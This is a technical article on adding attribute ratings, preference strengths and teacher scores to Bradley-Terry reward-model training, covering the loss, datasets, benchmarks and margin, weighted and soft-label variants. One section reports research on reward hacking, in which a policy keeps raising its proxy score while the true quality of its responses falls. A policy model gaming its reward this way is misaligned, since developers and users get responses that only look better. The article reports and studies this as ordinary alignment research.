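# Attribute ratings and teacher scores as extra supervision for Bradley-Terry reward models

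## What a pairwise winner teaches a reward model and what it leaves out

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which estimates how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models on qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

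Preference labels usually come from an annotator, either a person or another language model, who compares two responses to the same prompt and records only which one is better. Many researchers have tried adding finer information to these labels, and how much this can help depends on what a reward model can already learn from the winner alone.

### How a reward model is built and used

Most reward models start as ordinary language models. The last layer of a language model turns an internal vector into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes removing that layer and training the network to output one number instead. The rest of the original network, called the backbone, reads the prompt and response together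 and produces a vector, normally at the last token. The new part, called the head, is a linear layer in the standard design. It multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts, so the labels shape the backbone's vectors as well as the head's weights.

The finished reward model has two main uses. One is reinforcement learning, where the language model being trained is called the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this and subtracted a penalty from the reward as the policy drifted from its starting point. They measured the drift by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

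In best-of-n, the policy draws n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This is a form of optimisation even though the policy isn't trained. Its strength can be measured by the KL divergence from the original policy, which is log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used throughout their experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The divergence is about 1.8 for sixteen draws and about 5.9 for a thousand.

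### The Bradley-Terry loss

The standard training loss goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Every item has a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. For reward models it is convenient to write each strength as e raised to the power of the reward, so that the reward itself can be any number. Let r⁺ be the reward of the preferred response and r⁻ that of the rejected one. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r⁺) gives

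P(preferred response wins) = e^(r⁺) / (e^(r⁺) + e^(r⁻)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d), with d = r⁺ − r⁻.

The function σ is the sigmoid, and d is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training looks for the parameters under which the recorded winners are most probable, which amounts to minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

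L = −log σ(d).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the gap between the two scores, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. At a gap of −3, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, it is 3.05.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap d is σ(d) − 1. Its size is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong outcome. Because d = r⁺ − r⁻, the gradients on the two rewards are equal and opposite. A training step therefore raises r⁺ and lowers r⁻, strongly when the model has misranked the pair and weakly when it already has the order right. The gradient shrinks as d grows but never reaches zero.

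The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged, even if the constant differs from one prompt to the next. Because the loss doesn't set a zero point, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards before reinforcement learning so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0, and Gao and colleagues set the average reward of the starting policy to 0. Such shifts don't change which response best-of-n picks or which policy maximises reward minus penalty, since every response to a prompt gains the same amount. They do matter to anyone who wants to read a score on its own. A reward of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is not evidence that the first prompt got the better answer.

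### Two pairs with the same label

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. Both responses correctly name Canberra, but the first is a little smoother. Another user asks what dose of a medicine is safe for a child. The first response gives the right dose, and the second gives ten times as much. In both cases, the annotator marks the first response as the winner, and the reward model currently has a gap of 0.4 between the two responses.

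The model then gives both winners a 60% chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.4. The labels record only which answer won, so both pairs have the same loss, 0.51, and the same derivative, −0.40. If 55% of annotators would prefer the smoother answer about Canberra, the right gap for that pair is 0.2, and training is widening a gap that is already too wide. If 98% would prefer the correct dose, the right gap for that pair is 3.9, and the current gap is far too small.

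Two pairs with equal reward gaps can still move the model's parameters by different amounts. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the full gradient is the error factor σ(d) − 1 multiplied by the gradient of the reward gap d with respect to the parameters. For a linear head, that second factor is the difference between the two responses' vectors. When they grouped pairs with nearly the same error, the gradients within each group were larger for pairs whose vectors were farther apart.

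This distance is a poor measure of preference strength because it reflects how different two texts are, not how much better one is. For example, a working program and a copy with one fatal bug are close together. On a set of test pairs, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and received the weakest updates, even though a single error can make a reasoning answer worthless. Rescaling each pair's loss to remove this effect improved reasoning accuracy by over 5%.

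Winner labels carry some information about preference strength when there are enough of them. If a share p of annotators prefers the first response, and each vote enters the training data, the average derivative is σ(d) − p. This is zero when the model's probability matches p, so the model learns a small gap for a near-tie and a large one for a clear win. The information comes from disagreement among annotators. Gao and colleagues removed that disagreement in their experiments by always marking the higher-scoring response as the winner, and found that the resulting reward models were miscalibrated and needed rescaling.

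Preference data rarely has many votes on the same pair. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) contrasts this with chess, the classic use of Bradley-Terry ratings, where a modest number of players play a great many games. RLHF data has about as many responses as comparisons, so the reward model has to infer a response's strength from other, similar pairs. Noise makes this harder. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry loss treats all prompts as equally hard to judge, which Sun likened to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. An even split of votes may mean that two responses are equally good, or only that the prompt was hard to judge.

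### What the label omits, and three ways to supply it

First, a pairwise label doesn't record how much better the preferred response is. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), a paper on reward training for subjective tasks, argues that a reward model should learn the relative distance between two responses as well as their order. Asking annotators to rank more responses helps only a little. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank four to nine at a time, which yields up to 36 pairs per prompt, but a ranking still doesn't show how far apart the responses are.

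The label also doesn't record why an answer won. A winning answer may be more accurate, better organised or just longer. If longer answers win often enough in the data, a model that rewards length fits the labels about as well as one that rewards accuracy. And the label is relative, since one answer wins whether both are bad or both are excellent.

Researchers have tried three finer signals. Preference strength is a grade attached to the pair, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Attribute ratings score separate qualities of a single response, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and several public datasets contain them. A teacher score is a number that a stronger model gives a response, and a smaller reward model learns to reproduce it.

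A numerical rating can enter training as a replacement for the pairwise loss or as an auxiliary target beside it. As a replacement, it turns the task into regression: the head predicts the rating, the loss is the squared error, and winners play no part. As an auxiliary target, the squared error joins the Bradley-Terry loss in a sum. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one backbone in this way, with one head for winners and another for attribute ratings. (Preference strength belongs to the pair, so it can also go inside the pairwise loss, as a required margin or a weight.)

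Training on ratings with squared error fixes the absolute level of the predicted ratings, because adding 1 to every prediction changes the loss. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so it cannot fix their level. If the model has separate heads for ratings and winners, only the rating head's level is fixed. The ratings affect the winner head's scores only by changing the backbone's vectors. Adding ratings also makes experiments harder to interpret, because ratings often come with extra responses. A model trained with ratings may beat one trained without them simply because it saw more text.

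### Reward hacking, proxy reward and gold reward

Any reward model is an imperfect substitute for what people want, and a policy trained on it can exploit the imperfections. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy's score keeps rising while the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. The reward being optimised is called the proxy reward. To detect hacking, researchers need a more trusted measure that is not used in the optimisation, called the gold reward.

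In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable, so the definition cannot separate a good reward model from a bad one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test, which counts something as hacking only if the proxy was reasonable to begin with and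 the true reward falls below a set threshold.

Experimenters mostly measure the damage directly. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They treated its scores as the gold reward and trained smaller proxy models on the winners it chose. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is now the square root of the KL divergence, α is the initial rate of gain and β is how fast the gain erodes. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimising further makes the responses worse.

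More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced hacking in these experiments, even though each label still recorded only which response won. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the models learned almost nothing. A finer label therefore has to help more than spending the same effort on ordinary pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the benefit of adding pairs diminishes quickly. In its experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would multiply the gain by about 1.4 at most.

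The theory gives little support to the idea that richer labels would get around this limit. The proof of the upper bound depends on how many distinct responses the data contains, and it would still hold if every label gave the exact gold reward of both responses. However, the theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent. Real reward models generalise from one response to another, and finer labels would most plausibly help by improving that generalisation.

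### RewardBench and RM-Bench

Training a policy to test each reward model takes a lot of compute, so most papers report accuracy on fixed sets of pairs. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains prompts that each have one chosen and one rejected response. They cover ordinary chat, harder chat questions with deceptive wrong answers, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

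Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) objected in *RM-Bench* that many earlier tests took the good response from a strong language model and the bad one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. Their benchmark draws both responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o, except on harmful prompts, where a much smaller model without safety training supplies the bad response. In the chat portion, the bad response contains a planted factual error. In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation, 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

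Liu and colleagues write every response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. They then compare each good version with each bad one. Easy accuracy covers the comparisons in which the good response has the more elaborate style, normal accuracy those in which the styles match, and hard accuracy those in which the bad response does. The best model overall at the time scored 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing.

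Both benchmarks check only the order of rewards. A reward model could get the size of every gap badly wrong and still score 100%, so better spacing of rewards, which is much of the expected benefit of finer labels, may not change the score. Benchmark scores are also only loosely related to the performance of trained policies. Using policies trained on four reward models, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench results and performance on downstream tasks, compared with 0.21 reported for RewardBench. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

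*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of this with a harder benchmark. Most of its questions offer one correct response among four, which lowers the score from random guessing to 25%, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. A section on ties tests the spacing of scores by checking whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among equally valid ones. Scores on the benchmark track best-of-n results well. They predict PPO results less well, because performance can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different base models, even if the reward model scored well.

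## Where finer scores come from and how reliable they are

Ratings and preference strengths are judgements made by people or language models, and they contain errors. Much of the research on them uses two public sources. HelpSteer2 and its extensions, from NVIDIA, contain human judgements. UltraFeedback, from Tsinghua University and several partners, contains scores by GPT-4.

### Five ratings for each response

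For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. Most of the prompts came from a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last two are not measures of quality, so a 4 for verbosity means only that the response is long.

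Annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that they could use the first as a reference for the second. At least three people rated every response, and two more were added if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues then kept the three annotations that agreed most and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. They also dropped any prompt where the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. In all, they discarded about half of the annotations.

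They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. This squares the difference between two annotators' scores, so that 0 against 4 counts sixteen times as much as 0 against 1, and compares the result with chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between annotators) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 when annotators give identical scores and 0 when they agree no more than they would if their scores were randomly shuffled.

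| Attribute | Kappa, early ratings | Kappa, final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | – |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Clearer guidelines, better quality control and keeping only the three closest scores raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. Dropping the most disputed prompts raised it to 0.791. Kappa for coherence is low partly because most scores are near the top of the scale, with an average of 3.64 out of 4. Little disagreement is then expected by chance, so a few differences lower kappa a lot.

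### Seven options for comparing two responses

After rating both responses, the same annotators compared them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these comparisons a few months later in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators could say that either response was slightly better, better or much better, which became a score from −3 to 3, or that neither was valid. The scale had no 0 because the designers wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of declaring a tie.

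Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest scores, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They dropped the pair if those three scores spanned more than 2 points. For example, scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. Another 22% had averages that rounded to 0, as −1, −1 and 1 would, and excluding those from training too left 7,118 pairs.

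Kappa was 0.489 for the raw comparisons, 0.843 after outliers were removed and 0.878 after pairs scored 0 were also removed. The final figure isn't good evidence that comparing is more reliable than rating, even though it is higher than the 0.791 for helpfulness ratings. Removing outliers keeps the scores that are closest together within each pair, which is bound to raise kappa. Removing the pairs scored 0 raises it again because the scores of the remaining pairs are farther apart, which increases the disagreement expected by chance. The ratings had no equivalent of this second step. Before filtering, kappa was similar for the two formats, at 0.489 for comparisons and 0.465 for early helpfulness ratings.

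The filters remove some real disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those for the discarded prompts. In 24% of pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. The researchers looked for causes in a sample of these pairs, and a pair could have more than one. Verbosity contributed to the disagreement in 44% of the sample, formatting in 32%, errors in the responses in 24% and an unclear prompt in 22%. Errors can cause disagreement because annotators may miss them or weigh them differently.

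Averaging hides these differences of taste, and dropping the pair removes them from the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a regression model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points for pairs on which annotators agreed and a nearly as large gap, 1.22 points, for pairs on which they disagreed.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

HelpSteer2's annotators rated individual responses and also compared the same responses in pairs. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference score, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences came with a rating difference of 3 or 4. Some of this consistency comes from the procedure, since annotators compared two responses just after rating them.

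When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still had an overall preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons pick up differences too small for a five-point scale. That is plausible, but some of these preferences arose because annotators could not choose a tie. If three people chose at random between the two "slightly better" options, all three would agree a quarter of the time. With five people, at least three would always agree, so keeping the closest three scores would always produce a winner.

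Ratings and comparisons agree much less when people give them separately. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected human ratings of single responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, comparisons of the same responses, with ties allowed. The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the annotator, they agreed on 42% of 42,000 pairs. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other, while 14.2% of the human comparisons had opposite winners. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one only about two thirds of the time.

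The format human judges used also affected how well the trained reward models appeared to work. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When judges compared the picks with responses from an older OpenAI model, random picks won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks 39.2%, and the comparison model's picks 45.1%. When judges instead rated responses one at a time, the comparison model lost its lead, improving the win rate by 4.3 points while the ratings model improved it by 5.

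In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) mostly used tasks with correct answers, so they could check both formats for errors, which isn't possible in experiments like these. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small jobs, with 100 people per task. Some people gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities. Others chose the larger of two quantities, such as which pair of cities was farther apart. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors, treating a tie as half an error.

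| Task | Errors, direct comparison | Errors, numbers turned into comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures measure how often people disagreed with one another. Direct comparison did better in all seven tasks. It was also faster, partly because one answer covers two items.

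Comparing two responses directly can rank them more accurately than rating each one, because the comparison is a new measurement and its error can be smaller. Accurate ratings also imply a ranking, since a response that deserves a 4 ranks above one that deserves a 3. But by the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, no calculation on a set of measurements can add information about the thing measured, so turning ratings into a ranking can only lose information. This limit doesn't apply to direct comparisons, because people don't calculate them from ratings they have already made.

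Suppose two items differ in true quality by 1, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two ratings then has an error with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, so the ratings put the items in the wrong order 24% of the time. If someone who sees both items together can judge the difference with an error whose standard deviation is 0.7, they get the order wrong 8% of the time. In this model, direct comparison is more accurate whenever its error has a standard deviation less than √2 times that of a single rating.

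A comparison leaves out the size of the difference, so fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better final estimate. Shah and colleagues estimated the true values in three tasks from the pooled answers of five people. Comparisons gave a smaller squared error than numerical answers for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and pitch (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, numerical answers gave a slightly smaller squared error (0.350 against 0.358). The researchers recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one. Guessing a distance in miles is much harder than rating an answer from 0 to 4, so the advantage of comparisons may be smaller for reward-model data.

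### Personal scales and overlapping attributes

One annotator's 3 may be another's 4. If an annotator rates everything a point higher, the extra point cancels when the same person rates both responses to a prompt and only the difference is used. It doesn't cancel in regression, where the model predicts the rating itself. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people gave the top score of 7 to a large share of responses, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it to fewer than 5% and mostly chose 5 or 6. Averaging over several annotators, as HelpSteer2 does, reduces the effect of any one person's habits.

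Graded preferences have the same weakness. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the seven-option comparison on a larger scale, with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for programming questions. Kappa after filtering was 0.890. One contractor's annotators handled the general, science and programming questions, and their scores were most often close to 2 or −2. Another contractor handled the multilingual questions, where scores clustered around 0.

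Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its annotators to make stronger judgements. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the responses closer in quality. If the contractors did differ, their annotators meant different things by "better". Kappa wouldn't reveal this, because it measures agreement among annotators who judged the same pair, and the annotators for each pair all worked for the same contractor.

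The meaning of a score also depends on the annotators' instructions. HelpSteer3 had its programming annotators consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their comparisons got 54.8%, compared with 50% for guessing, on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Attribute ratings may also fail to measure separate things. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so either one accounts for 89% of the variation in the other. This may be due to the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgements of specific qualities. An annotator who found an answer unhelpful may have marked down its correctness as well.

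The high correlation between correctness and helpfulness could have causes other than a halo effect. Wang and colleagues point out that nearly all the responses were coherent, so differences in helpfulness came mainly from factual accuracy. The correlation was lower, at 0.85, in the original HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with weaker responses and one annotator for each. Averaging three annotators' ratings removes some random error, which by itself tends to raise correlations. The same people rated all five attributes, so the data can't separate a halo effect from a real connection; testing that would require different people to rate different attributes. Whatever the cause, the correctness rating adds little information to the helpfulness rating, while verbosity is almost independent of helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.06.

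*RLBFF* (2025), also from NVIDIA, replaces the rating scale with yes-or-no answers. Its method, reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, uses written comments on a response to extract principles with yes-or-no answers, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". The reward model learns to judge whether a response satisfies a given principle, and users can choose the principle that matters to them. Yes-or-no answers leave less room for people to apply their own scales, although people may still have different thresholds for a yes.

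### GPT-4 as the annotator

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. Four models from a pool of 17 responded to each of 63,967 prompts. This gave 255,864 responses, about twelve times as many as in HelpSteer2. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep the scores consistent, the researchers gave GPT-4 a written description of every score, showed it all four responses to a prompt together and required a reason for each score.

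Three students compared 400 pairs of responses to test how well GPT-4 matched human judgement. GPT-4 agreed with the individual students 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. With ties allowed, random choices would agree 33% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 could replace one student about as well as another student could. It did worse on reasoning tasks, where an expert checked the answers and sided with the students over GPT-4. Collecting more GPT-4 ratings wouldn't remove its consistent errors, such as a preference for its own writing.

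Cui and colleagues also tested whether scores for four aspects are more useful than one overall score. They trained two reward models on the same additional data, one with the average of the four aspect scores and the other with an overall score from GPT-4. The first averaged 71.0% across four sets of human comparisons and the second 69.9%, with most of the difference on a single set. This gain may have come from comparing responses side by side, because GPT-4 saw four responses together when it scored the aspects but only one at a time when it gave an overall score.

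It isn't clear whether UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2 trains better reward models. Wang and colleagues cite a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback that did little better than chance on RewardBench's harder chat questions. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%, but it was ten times larger and from a newer generation. On RewardBench overall, however, the HelpSteer2 paper lists an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GPT-4-generated data at 90.8%, ahead of its own 70-billion-parameter model at 88.8%. RewardBench may favour models trained with GPT-4-generated data, because GPT-4 chose the correct answers for some of the harder chat questions.

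HelpSteer3 compared several other datasets more fairly, using the same 70-billion-parameter backbone and the same loss. The model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 77.3% on RM-Bench, compared with 76.3% for INF-ORM-Preference and 73.6% for Skywork-Preference, which both mix human and model labels. The full HelpSteer3 set, which has more than four times as many pairs as HelpSteer2-Preference, reached 78.5%. A small, carefully filtered set of human comparisons can therefore compete with other collections, but the datasets differed in prompts and responses as well as labels, and the test did not include UltraFeedback.

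### Asking what a better answer is worth

On a scale from 0 to 4, the step from 0 to 1 may matter more or less than the step from 3 to 4. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose using money as a scale with equal steps. They ask annotators how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Economists call such feedback cardinal because it includes the size of a preference, while ordinal feedback gives only the order.

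Their main theorem is that no training method that uses only winner labels can always select the best model. For the proof, suppose two candidate models differ on two prompts. Model A gives the better medical answer, and model B writes the better poem. One developer cares more about medicine and another more about poetry, but both agree on which answer to each prompt is better. Their winner labels are therefore identical, so any method that uses only those labels must choose the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

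The proof assumes that annotators never disagree, so it doesn't cover what a Bradley-Terry model can learn from split votes. Whitfill and Slocum argue that votes show how widely people agree, not how much the choice matters. For example, nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley-Terry would assign both pairs the same large reward gap.

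With w as the amount an annotator would pay, the reward model minimises

L = (r⁺ − r⁻ − w)².

This fixes the size of each reward gap, but still not the level of the rewards. By a second theorem, the method finds the best model if the data cover every prompt and response, the stated amounts are accurate, and a five-dollar improvement is worth exactly five one-dollar improvements.

Five people made more than 25,000 such judgements on existing chatbot conversations. Stating an amount took them roughly 6–10% longer than picking a winner. The amounts were never paid, and some judgements used a reference improvement as the unit instead of dollars. To correct for differences in personal scale, the researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. One of the highest values was 6.34, for a proper list of data structures in place of an error message, and one of the lowest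 was 0.13, for a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

These labels were checked less than HelpSteer2's. Only one person judged each training pair, so judgments couldn't be averaged or outliers removed. On a small shared set, agreement was about 67%.

Whitfill and Slocum tested the labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They compared ordinary DPO with a version that fits the stated amounts. On new pairs, ordinary DPO chose the preferred response 51.1% of the time and the other version 51.6%, both barely better than guessing. Weighting each pair by its stated amount raised the scores to 52.8% and 56.7%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, ordinary DPO did better, with 66.7% against 55.6%. Fitting the amounts therefore improved accuracy on pairs with larger amounts but left overall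 accuracy about the same.

In a simulation, a reward model replaced the annotators and supplied exact gaps. The version trained on gaps earned 50% more reward than ordinary DPO, and its reward after 2,000 training steps was higher than DPO's after 14,000. Human labels are much noisier than these exact gaps. A smaller experiment with real annotators was closer to the theorem's setting. People judged pairs of responses to three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. Across 401 trials, the method that used how much people said they preferred a response favoured the model they wanted 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the method that used only winners.

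## Putting the strength of a preference into the pairwise loss

Whitfill and Slocum's annotators gave an amount of money, which a squared-error loss can use directly. Most datasets record only a grade of 1, 2 or 3 for the strength of a preference. These numbers have no unit, so a developer has to decide how each grade should affect the reward gap d. Researchers have tried adding a margin, weighting the loss, replacing the winner label with a probability, and learning from the data which gaps correspond to each grade.

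### Margins, weights and soft labels

Meta used a margin in the reward models for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. The margin is a number m subtracted from the gap inside the sigmoid:

L = −log σ(d − m).

Stronger preferences get larger margins. One of Meta's settings was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a negligible difference. Subtracting the margin m from the reward gap shifts the loss curve to the right, so a pair with a gap of 4 and a margin of 3 has the same loss as an ordinary pair with a gap of 1. Training keeps widening the gap even after it reaches m, because the loss there is still 0.69 and its derivative is −0.5.

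In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues introduced scaled Bradley-Terry, which multiplies the loss by the strength:

L = −m log σ(d).

A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times in the training data. This matters when pairs conflict. Suppose three pairs each contain a formal and an informal answer, and the reward model can't distinguish the pairs. Annotators found the informal answer slightly better in two of them and the formal answer much better in the third. Under the plain loss, the reward gap that minimizes the loss is 0.69 in favour of the informal answer, which was preferred in two of the three pairs. Under the scaled loss, the formal answer has a total weight of 3 against 2, and the best gap is 0.41 in its favour.

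Soft labels replace the certainty that one response won with a probability p:

L = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

Apple used this loss for the language models it described in 2024. Typical values of the soft label p for four grades of preference, from strongest to weakest, are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap d is σ(d) − p, the same as when a share p of annotators votes for the preferred response. A soft label of 0.95 therefore treats one person's "much better" as if 95 out of 100 people had chosen that response. The loss is lowest at d = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.94 for a label of 0.95 and 0.62 for a label of 0.65.

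### One pair under each loss

Suppose an annotator rates one response "much better" than the other, which gives the pair a strength of 3 and a soft label of 0.95. The table shows the loss at three reward gaps, with the derivative in brackets.

| Loss | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 (−0.27) | 0.05 (−0.05) | 0.01 (−0.01) |
| Margin of 3 | 2.13 (−0.88) | 0.69 (−0.50) | 0.13 (−0.12) |
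| Weight of 3 | 0.94 (−0.81) | 0.15 (−0.14) | 0.02 (−0.02) |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.36 (−0.22) | 0.20 (+0.003) | 0.26 (+0.04) |

Training widens the gap when the derivative is negative. For the plain, margin and scaled losses, the derivative is negative at every gap, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Of the four, only the soft-label loss has its minimum at a finite gap, 2.94. Beyond that, its derivative is positive and training narrows the gap, much as regression on the gap would.

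Soft labels never widen a gap faster than the plain loss does. Even for a strong preference, the derivative at a gap of 1 is −0.22 with the soft label and −0.27 with the plain loss. Soft labels separate the grades by limiting the gap for pairs with weaker preferences.

The margin and scaled losses have similar derivatives at a gap of 1, but they differ when the model misranks the pair. At a gap of −3, the derivative is about −1 for the margin loss and −2.9 for the scaled loss. The margin loss's derivative can't exceed 1 in size, so a badly misranked strong preference counts no more than a badly misranked weak one. The margin mainly affects pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Wang and colleagues saw this as a drawback, because a loss of 2.13 on a correctly ranked pair could lead the model away from a correct prediction.

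### Results with the same pairs

Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same 6,766 pairs, starting each time from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. These are the RewardBench accuracies, in per cent:

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
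| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The margin made no difference overall, and the weight added 1.2 points. The prompts, responses and annotators were the same, so the extra data that often comes with finer labels can't explain the gain. Selection might explain some of it, because for each loss the researchers tried three learning rates, saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. Choosing models by their test scores favours lucky runs, and 1.2 points is small enough for luck to matter.

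The gain also doesn't show that the model learned how far apart responses should be. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators probably make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones. Giving strong preferences a weight of 3 would then give cleaner labels more influence, which could improve accuracy even if preference strength carried no other useful information. Weighting pairs by annotator agreement instead of preference strength would help separate the two explanations.

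The choice of loss made almost no difference when the same researchers trained policies with DPO. Policies trained with the plain, margin and scaled versions of the DPO loss scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests on which GPT-4 judges the responses. The margin of error was about 3 points.

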